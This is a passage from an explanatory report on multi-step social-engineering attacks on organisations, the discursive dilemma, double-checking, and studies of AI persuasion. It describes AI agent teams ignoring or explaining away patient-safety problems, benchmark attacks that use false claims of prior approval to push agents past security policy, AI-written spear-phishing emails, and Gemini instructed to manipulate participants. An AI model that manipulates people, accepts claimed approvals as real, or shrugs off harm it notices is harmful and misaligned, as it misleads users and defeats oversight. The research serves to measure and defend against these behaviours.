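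Dobkin and his colleagues contrast this with access control in operating systems. An operating system can break a complicated operation into steps and allow or deny each one separately. A database has to take account of what the user has already learned, so the right response to a question depends on the earlier questions.

They also show that limiting the questions can help. Suppose each question asks for the total of *k* people, any two questions share at most *r* people, and the user already knows *l* of the values. The user then needs at least 1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r* questions to work out a new one. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, a user who starts with nothing needs at least ten questions, while a user who already knows five values needs at least five. A cap of eight questions would therefore stop the first user but might not stop the second, and the people who run the database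 may not know how much a user already knows.

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues note in *NCSC Technical Report*, a guide for the US government's computer security centre, that many researchers had assumed users draw conclusions only from what is in the database, whereas real adversaries also use what they have learned elsewhere. They add that information can leak in this way without anyone penetrating a security mechanism. Both points apply to Apple, whose check depended on four digits that the caller had got from another company. The Honan case differs in that Amazon and Apple were giving a stranger things that only Honan should have had. Better identity checks would have stopped his attackers, but they would not stop a user who is entitled to ask.

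### Retries and refusals

An attack that depends on several grants looks fragile. Suppose an attacker needs one grant from each of four desks, and the staff at each desk independently approve such requests 30% of the time. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

If the attacker gets ten independent tries at each desk, the chance that a desk refuses all ten times is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The attacker therefore gets each grant about 97.2% of the time and all four about 89% of the time. An attacker who needs several people to agree must find requests that hardly anyone would refuse if each person can be asked only once, but not if the attacker can make repeated independent tries.

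Retries help so much because the attacker keeps what earlier desks have granted. Ammann and his colleagues assumed this property, which is called monotonicity. If a refusal anywhere erased the previous grants, ten attempts from scratch would together have only about an 8% chance of success. The grants did persist in Honan's case, where the card that the caller added on the first call to Amazon was still on the account for the second.

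The 89% figure also assumes that each try is independent. That is reasonable if the outcome depends on which agent answers. If it depends on the desk's rules, and 30% of desks have lax ones, a strict desk will refuse the tenth call just as it refused the first. The overall chance then stays at 0.8% no matter how often the attacker calls. Real desks are probably somewhere in between. An attacker could also do better than 89%, since a refusal may reveal what the desk will accept next time.

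Assuming independence also ignores that a refusal can get the attacker caught. An agent who turns down a suspicious caller might lock the account, call the real employee or warn the other desks. Ammann and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, and including it changes the result a great deal.

Let *p* be the chance that a desk grants a request and *d* the chance that a refusal ends the whole attack. The attacker can try as often as they like. Each try ends in a grant, with probability *p*, or in a refusal that stops the attack, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or in a refusal that has no consequences, after which the attacker tries again. Only the first two outcomes settle anything, so the chance of eventually getting the grant is

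*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* at 30% and *d* at 5%, this comes to 0.3/0.335, or about 90% for each desk. Raising it to the fourth power gives 64% for the whole attack. The table shows how quickly the figure falls as refusals become more dangerous.

| Chance that a refusal ends the attack | Chance of getting all four grants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 12% |
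| 100% | 0.8% |

In every row, each desk grants 30% of the requests it gets, and only the consequences of a refusal differ. An attacker who faces no consequences is refused more than nine times on average before getting the fourth grant, so the organisation has plenty of chances to notice. At these grant rates, the attack depends on staff forgetting the refusals or never sharing them.

When a caller to Apple failed Honan's security questions, the agent had good reason to be suspicious but moved on to an easier test in the same call.

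Sharing refusals does much less against requests that people nearly always grant. If staff at each desk say yes 95% of the time, the attacker still needs all four grants but meets only about one refusal in every five attacks. Even if each refusal has a 30% chance of ending the attack, about 94% of attacks succeed. The organisation would have to connect the requests it granted to catch such an attacker.

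## How an organisation can approve what none of its members would

An organisation that never connects the requests it grants can approve something that everyone in it would have refused. This can happen without an attacker, even when everybody is honest and follows the rules. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges.

### Three judges and three conditions

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes a panel of three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Damages are due if and only if the defendant had a duty to take care, behaved negligently and caused harm by doing so. The judges agree to vote on each condition and then apply the law to the results.

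| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Panel | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

Each of the three judges thinks a different condition fails, so each would refuse damages. But every condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel awards damages that none of its members thinks are due.

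*The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) traces the history of the problem. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986 as a puzzle about courts, the "doctrinal paradox". The philosopher Philip Pettit later renamed it the *discursive dilemma*, because any group that has to give reasons for its decisions can run into it. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these for every set of opinions the members might hold.

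The panel used what List calls the *premise-based procedure*, in which the group votes on each condition, or premise, and derives the conclusion by logic. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the group votes only on the conclusion, and members keep their reasons private. The judges would then have refused damages unanimously, but the panel couldn't have said which condition had failed, because for each condition, a majority thought it held.

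The main attraction of the premise-based procedure is that it lets a group give reasons for its decisions, which matters to companies as well as courts. If an auditor asks why an accountant can use the payments system, "the help desk identified her and her manager confirmed that she needs it" is a better answer than "most of us thought it was fine".

Nehring shows that the judges could avoid the problem by requiring a larger majority for each condition. If three conditions must all hold, each would need the support of more than two thirds of the group. Fewer than a third of the members would then oppose any condition that passed. Even if each condition had different opponents, they would add up to less than the whole group, so at least one member would accept all three conditions and support the conclusion. In general, *K* conditions need majorities of more than 1 − 1/*K*. On a panel of three,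 more than two thirds means everyone, so any judge could block any condition.

This fix works only when the decision requires every condition. A help desk might instead accept any two of four proofs of identity. Nehring proves that if a group settles the conditions of such a rule one at a time, the result can contradict its members' unanimous view, whatever majorities it requires. The only way to rule this out is to let one member decide everything.

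### Giving each condition to a specialist

Companies seldom vote on whether a request meets its conditions. They usually assign each condition to someone whose job is to check it. The accountant's access to the payments system was granted under a rule that combined three of these checks, one each by the help desk, her manager and an administrator. This is a *distributed* premise-based procedure, in which different people settle different premises.

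Nehring credits Dietrich and List with showing, in 2004, that a group can overrule the unanimous view of its members by having a different expert decide each premise. This can happen with the three judges too. If Judge 1 decides only on duty, Judge 2 only on negligence and Judge 3 only on causation, each says yes and the defendant is held liable.

Delegation is also riskier than voting. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help when only one person decides each condition, and a condition can pass even if most members reject it. Suppose Judge 1 accepts only duty, Judge 2 only negligence and Judge 3 only causation. A vote would defeat each condition two to one, but all three pass if each judge decides the one they accept.

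Organisations delegate anyway because specialists are usually better at judging questions in their own field. If a specialist judges a condition correctly 95% of the time and other staff do so 70% of the time, a majority vote among three other staff would be right only about 78% of the time. Relying on the specialist therefore leads to fewer honest mistakes.

The judges and the approvers differ in a few ways, one of which matters a great deal for defence. The judges all have a view on damages, but the administrator who switches on the accountant's access probably has no view on whether the person using it should be able to pay suppliers, because nobody asked. So "no member would approve the attack" means that members would refuse if somebody showed them the whole attack, not that any of them has considered it.

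The judges also disagree with one another, while the victims of a distributed attack may agree completely. Suppose an impostor had made the accountant's request. If asked directly whether the accountant should have her access back, the manager would have said yes, because he believed she had made the request. Asking for a verdict on the conclusion would solve the judges' problem, since each judge's private verdict is correct given that judge's own views. It would not help the manager unless he also learned something new, such as how the help desk had identified the caller.

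Finally, an attacker can look for the kind of awkward pattern that the judges' opinions fall into by chance. The attacker can present the false premise to whoever is least able to check it, and use whatever one employee grants to satisfy the next.

Part of the comparison holds up, because in both cases a rule can produce an outcome without anyone choosing it. Under the working definition of a distributed attack, nobody who grants an act decides on the outcome. This doesn't imply that the staff were careless, since a group using a premise-based procedure reaches decisions this way even when everyone is attentive and doing the job well.

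Nehring argues that when every member objects to the decision a group's rule produces, their objection should carry great weight if they share an interest in the result, but much less if they share a responsibility, as judges do in applying the law. A company guarding its own money seems closer to the first case, so an employee who happens to see a whole request and dislikes it should be able to stop it.

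Nehring also discusses an academic journal that accepts a paper if its referees find it valid, novel and interesting. A majority could find that the paper has each quality, even though every referee recommends rejection. In practice, an editor reads all the reports and can notice this, but many approval chains have nobody in that role.

### What a bank's employees knew between them

If an organisation's knowledge is scattered among its staff, it isn't obvious what the organisation itself knows. American courts have had to answer this because companies can commit crimes that require knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days.

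A customer called James McDonough made the withdrawals on 31 visits to the same branch between May 1983 and July 1984. On each visit, he handed one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the teller gave him more than $10,000 in a single bundle. The bank recorded each cheque as a separate item. It reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

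McDonough split the money on paper, but one teller saw all the cheques and handed over all the cash, so this was far from a distributed attack. The court relied on the use of a single teller when it held that each visit was a single reportable transaction.

The case is best known for the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one facet of the reporting requirement, another knew a second and another a third, then "the bank knows them all." The judge was adding up the employees' knowledge of the law, which nobody needed to do for the withdrawals because the teller could see them.

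The bank objected that a jury could use this instruction to convict it merely for poor internal communications, and argued that a corporation doesn't know something just because two parts of it each have half the information. The appeals court disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the pieces. To convict, the jury also had to find that the failure was wilful, either because an employee deliberately didn't file a report or because the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

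The jury may not have needed to add together what different employees knew. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of trying to avoid the reports. The jury acquitted Murphy, another head teller and McDonough, but there was strong evidence that individuals knew what was going on. The case is therefore good authority for the rule about summed knowledge, but a poor example of a company in which nobody knew all the relevant facts.

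*United States v. Anzalone* is a better example. The First Circuit had decided it two years earlier and distinguished it in this ruling. A customer bought three $8,500 cheques on one day from three tellers at two branches of the same bank. He then bought nine more on nine separate days, each for less than the $10,000 reporting limit. Every teller saw one ordinary purchase. The court held that the bank had committed no crime, because it didn't know that the customer had structured his purchases to avoid a report. One judge thought the bank should have reported the three same-day purchases anyway.

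The Treasury later changed the rule to require banks to treat a customer's cash transactions in a single day as one if they totalled more than $10,000. Banks then had to add up purchases like those the three tellers had seen separately.

The bank's objection has more force in daily work than it had in court. Nobody can act on combined knowledge that exists only in a judge's instructions. A court could say that the museum knew about the new address, the crate and the courier, but the guard at the loading bay knew only a name and a label.

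If the museum's staff had pooled what each of them knew, they would have had reason to be suspicious and perhaps to telephone the partner gallery on its old number, but they still would not have known that a thief had sent the requests.

*Collective Wisdom* holds that a group needs an organisational structure, such as a vote or a set procedure for discussion, to form a collective judgement. By that standard, the museum had no judgement about the painting, because several employees had each judged only smaller things.

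But the objection is weaker when a court is deciding who should be responsible. The company decides how to divide the work, and it is in the best position to combine what its employees know. If scattered knowledge were an excuse, a company could protect itself by making sure that no employee learned too much. Adding up what employees knew is a reasonable way to measure what the organisation could have found out, though it poorly describes what its staff could have done at the time.

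### Two approvers and one false record

Organisations often respond to this kind of risk by adding another approver. How much this helps depends on whether the approvers make mistakes independently.

Suppose each of two approvers misses 10% of bad requests. If their misses are independent, both approvers miss 1% of bad requests (0.1 × 0.1). If they both rely on the same record, and every miss happens because that record is false, they miss the same requests, so the second approver adds no protection and 10% of bad requests get through.

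Real approvers are likely to fall somewhere in between. Say that a fraction *q* of bad requests come with a record so convincing that it fools everyone who relies on it, and that each approver misses a fraction *r* of the rest independently. One approver then misses *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* of all bad requests, and *n* approvers all miss

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*ⁿ.

The table keeps each approver's own miss rate at 10% and varies the part that comes from the shared record.

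| Bad requests whose record fools everyone | Two approvers both miss | Three approvers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Adding approvers never brings the approval rate for bad requests below *q*, the share that come with a convincing false record. If *q* is 5%, a third approver lowers the rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and a tenth would barely change it.

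A deliberate attack is worse than any case in the table. An organisation would estimate *q* from the bad requests it usually sees, most of which may be mistakes. An attacker who can get a false statement into the ticket at the first desk sends only requests of the kind that fool everyone, so for that attacker *q* is close to 100%. When the accountant's manager and the finance administrator both rely on the help desk's note that it verified the caller, their two approvals rest on a single identity check.

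### Do second checkers actually check?

The calculation treats each approver's miss rate as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking too. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. It is closely related to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), tested this with 36 people, nearly all of them students, in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. Participants had two other jobs to do while monitoring an automated system. In each of 144 trials, the system gave a diagnosis, which they could verify by opening two readings. Some participants thought they were monitoring alone, while others thought that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would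 count.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked independently at the solo rate, they would have covered about 137. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest advantage for pairs, but it does show that each partner did less. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort, not how many errors people caught.

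*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that did measure errors. Participants who shared the job and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better. The loafing therefore seems to depend on whether anyone will find out who failed to check.

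Adding more people could make a crew less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear weapons and facilities. If each new person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but a larger crew does worse.

In an approval chain, people check one after another, and the evidence on this arrangement is more favourable to second checkers. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search blurred images for a rare letter E, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In one experiment with 60 participants, paired inspectors couldn't see their partner's results and searched as hard as people working alone. Pairs found about 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors.

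In another experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks they thought a colleague had made. The marks were scripted and always correct, but they stopped appearing in the last quarter of the session. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But the second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone, and pairs still found far more targets in the last quarter than solo inspectors did. In an earlier study that Cymek reviews, second checkers who had other tasks to do at the same time, as a busy manager does, cut their effort substantially when they could see the first person's results.

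Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a child. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but the nurses independently double-checked only 36 of them (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by reading out the dose before the colleague had worked it out.

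The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. That might be because nurses take voluntary checks more seriously, or because careful nurses volunteer more often. The study was observational, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well independent checking would work.

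Other research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found three of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a later review, explains that in an independent check, the second nurse must start from the doctor's original order and finish before looking at the first nurse's work.

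Approvers usually can't meet this standard. Everyone in Cymek's experiments could examine the image, so a careful second inspector had a real chance of finding what the first had missed. The finance administrator has only the ticket, and reading it more carefully wouldn't provide separate evidence about the caller.

### When the approvers are AI systems

Companies have begun to give support and approval work to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Agents don't get bored, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that they often check less carefully in a group than alone.

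In one experiment, a single agent and a team of nine agents running the same model received the same software jobs. In the team, a manager agent divided each job into eight parts, and eight coder agents built one part each. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

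Teams of agents tended to sacrifice patient safety, writing programs that caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

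To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. When agents in teams did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say that someone else should deal with it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for these behaviours.

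This is good evidence that responsibility was diffused on one job, but weaker evidence that diffusion is the general cause. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. The researchers also observed the behaviours without controlling them, so something else could have caused both the lack of testing and the bad results.

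Some of the remedies the researchers tried closely resemble an approval chain. In one, a coder couldn't finish its part until a reviewer approved it. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat. On the sepsis job, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

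The best results came when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it, and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. This raised the team's sepsis score by 32 points and its recommender score by about nine. The safety lead is in much the same position as the journal editor, who looks at the whole paper and can reject it. But all the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and no attacker was trying to fool them. The results are therefore evidence about whether agents look at the whole system, but not about whether they would recognise a false request if they did.

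*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) does include deception. Most of its 35 tasks tempt an AI agent to break a security policy, and several use a false claim that somebody else has already given approval. In one, a caller says that a manager has authorised a change of email address. In another, a collaborator writes that the engineers in charge have signed off on exceeding a computing quota. Like the finance administrator, the agent receives a statement about an approval instead of the approval itself.

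The researchers tested 14 models, first without a user and then in conversation with a simulated one. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time without a user and 41.1% with one. With a user, they succeeded 54.1% of the time on infrastructure tasks, which include the false quota approval, and 16.9% on customer support tasks, which include the false authorisation from a manager. Both groups also contain tasks with no false approval, and the researchers did not score false approvals separately, so these figures don't measure how often a false approval itself made an attack succeed.

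The differences between models were even larger. With a user present, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.3% of the time against GPT-5-nano, a small model run at its lowest reasoning setting. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a current model.

The benchmark's repeated trials are more useful for judging whether a second AI approver would help. In runs on a subset of the models, agents passed 72.2% of single attempts and passed two attempts at the same task 66.6% of the time. Both attempts therefore failed about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% if the failures had been independent. When one attempt failed, a second attempt at the same task succeeded only about one time in five. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the agents on settings that keep their answers as consistent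 as possible, which probably makes the failures cluster more. Still, a company that has the same model approve a request twice should expect the second approval to repeat most of the first one's mistakes.

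## What one-on-one influence tests measure

One-on-one tests of a model's influence differ in what the AI has to do, what the researchers compare it with and what they count as success. A claim that AI is more persuasive than people is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

In most of these tests, participants rate a belief, have a conversation and rate it again. Researchers randomly assign who talks to the AI and who gets something else, so if the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation probably caused the difference.

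### Changing someone's mind

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with highly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who was trying to raise that rating. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Success meant raising participants' ratings more than ratings rose in the control group.

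| Persuaders | Number of people | Extra agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching for 43 of them consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

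The researchers then limited the AI to message lengths and reply times similar to the debaters'. It normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Human and AI groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say, though the experiment limited length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

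In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements across two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### Getting someone to act

A person can change an opinion on a survey without giving anything up, so some researchers also measure what people do. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI that discussed something else. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

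People who talked to Claude gave 21p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. This is good evidence that AI can influence behaviour as well as opinions. The sums were tiny, though, and the money was a bonus that participants had just received.

Changing what people believe doesn't always change what they do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, and the AI had a large effect on these when it argued against the theory but little effect when it argued for it. A researcher who measured only beliefs would have concluded that the AI was about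 as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them.

Phishing trials measure actions rather than beliefs. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked a link. The paper came out in 2026, but the trial dates from 2024. An automated tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to research each person online and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. Both models are now much less capable than the best available.

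| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI clearly did better than ordinary spam. Its tie with the experts is much less certain because each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

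A formatting error also helped the experts. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of their 24 emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked. The click rate for the other 13 works out to only about 38%. The comparison was unequal in another way, because the AI tailored each email to one person's work, while the experts used a broad invitation meant to appeal to researchers in many fields.

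The participants may have been easier targets than most employees. They had signed up at universities to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. The study also counted any click as a success, whatever happened next. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want to measure how often a click leads to a compromise, such as someone entering a password.

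### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in the same people. Their March 2026 paper reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated how far they supported a policy, how they would divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third of them then read flip cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. The researchers instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative techniques with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent facts.

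The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already on the right side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Afterwards, participants could take two actions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, which was $3 in the US, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on the investment plan they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

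The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate them. The percentages come from the paper's participant counts, and the odds ratios are in brackets.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47% → 56% (1.46) | 17% → 49% (4.76) | 58% → 59% (1.04) |
| Belief flipped | 31% → 49% (2.10) | 35% → 65% (3.44) | 46% → 55% (1.42) |
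| Signed petition or sought advice | 34% → 40% (1.34) | 17% → 20% (1.20) | 20% → 21% (1.07) |
| Committed money | 12% → 15% (1.25) | 52% → 62% (1.52) | 10% → 11% (1.16) |

An odds ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. Higher ratios can sound more dramatic than the corresponding percentages. In finance, the odds of flipping a belief were 3.44 times as high with the AI as with the cards, but the share of people who flipped less than doubled.

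Seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant: the five largest belief effects, the petition signatures and the money staked in the finance studies. The AI usually had more effect on beliefs than on actions. In the policy studies, it flipped far more beliefs than the cards did, but the rise in donations was small enough to be due to chance.

The significant effect on money is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the measure as whether people staked the bonus on their own final plan. Someone who ignored the AI's advice and staked the bonus on the opposite plan would apparently count as a success. The result may show that talking to an AI made people more willing to invest, whether or not they followed its advice.

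The results also depend on the comparison group, because the cards it saw were themselves an attempt to persuade. In the health studies, the researchers presented the cards as reviews from focus groups, and these cards changed more beliefs than the policy or finance cards did. Gemini may have looked weak on health partly because it was compared with more persuasive cards. Without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened significantly fewer health beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%).

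The researchers also found clear differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons included the people who had only read cards, so they show that participants behaved differently across the three countries but don't establish that the AI influenced them differently.

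### Why counting manipulative cues is not enough

Testing thousands of people is slow and expensive. Counting how often a model tries to manipulate someone would be much easier, but it could replace those tests only if it predicted how often the model succeeds.

Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model search Gemini's messages in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the messages when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the two versions were about equally successful. With the instructions, Gemini flipped 49% of opposing beliefs, and 40% of participants signed the petition. With only the hidden goal, the figures were 46% and 39%.

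People were less likely to come round to the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some other group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These cues are only correlated with the outcomes, and the AI may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

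In the health studies, though, instructions to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. The researchers didn't count manipulative cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the cues caused the increase. The evidence supports their cautious conclusion that the frequency of such cues doesn't *consistently* predict success.

This is why they call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that its success depends on the person as well as the model.

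Replacing the person with a simulation doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers had an AI play the participant, Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its messages when instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when not. Both rates are more than double those with real people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Their argument for testing on real people is convincing, but their tests measure influence between one AI and one person at a time, and they acknowledge that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

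### Persuasion over eight weeks

In most of these experiments, participants had agreed to discuss the subject on which the AI was trying to influence them. When people use a chatbot in everyday life, the subject has to come up first.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this more realistic situation with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them. The study measured success by change in attitude towards the policy.

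Eight weeks of covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

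The effect may have been small because the covert arguments were weak or because the topic seldom came up, and the overall result doesn't separate these causes. The distinction hardly matters for elections, where the total effect is what counts. It matters more for fraud, because a scammer can start the conversation and help desk staff are paid to answer.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is a reasonable challenge to reading the experiments as a forecast, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to see, so a lack of known cases is only modest evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for such a gap, which is that few people outside a paid survey would spend 14 minutes in a text conversation with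 a stranger about public policy.

### Do scores carry over between tasks?

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) studied six models and found almost no sign that a model that was unusually manipulative in one task tended to be so in others. This matters because a developer can't test a model in every situation.

The researchers ran 13,590 simulated scenarios across six tasks. The models bargained over tokens, argued for false claims in debates, contributed to a shared village fund, sold products, rated candidates on a committee and sorted an email inbox. The researchers varied the instructions, the rewards and how useful manipulation would be, and measured how often, or how strongly, each model manipulated. In the sales task, for example, they counted misleading or false answers to a buyer's questions.

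The researchers ranked the models from most to least manipulative on each of the first five tasks and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tasks produced the same ranking, 0 that the rankings were unrelated, and −1 that they were reversed. The average correlation across the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055. Four of the correlations were negative, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

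With only six models ranked, any one of these correlations could be far off by chance. But if models had a strong general tendency to manipulate, the average correlation should have been well above zero.

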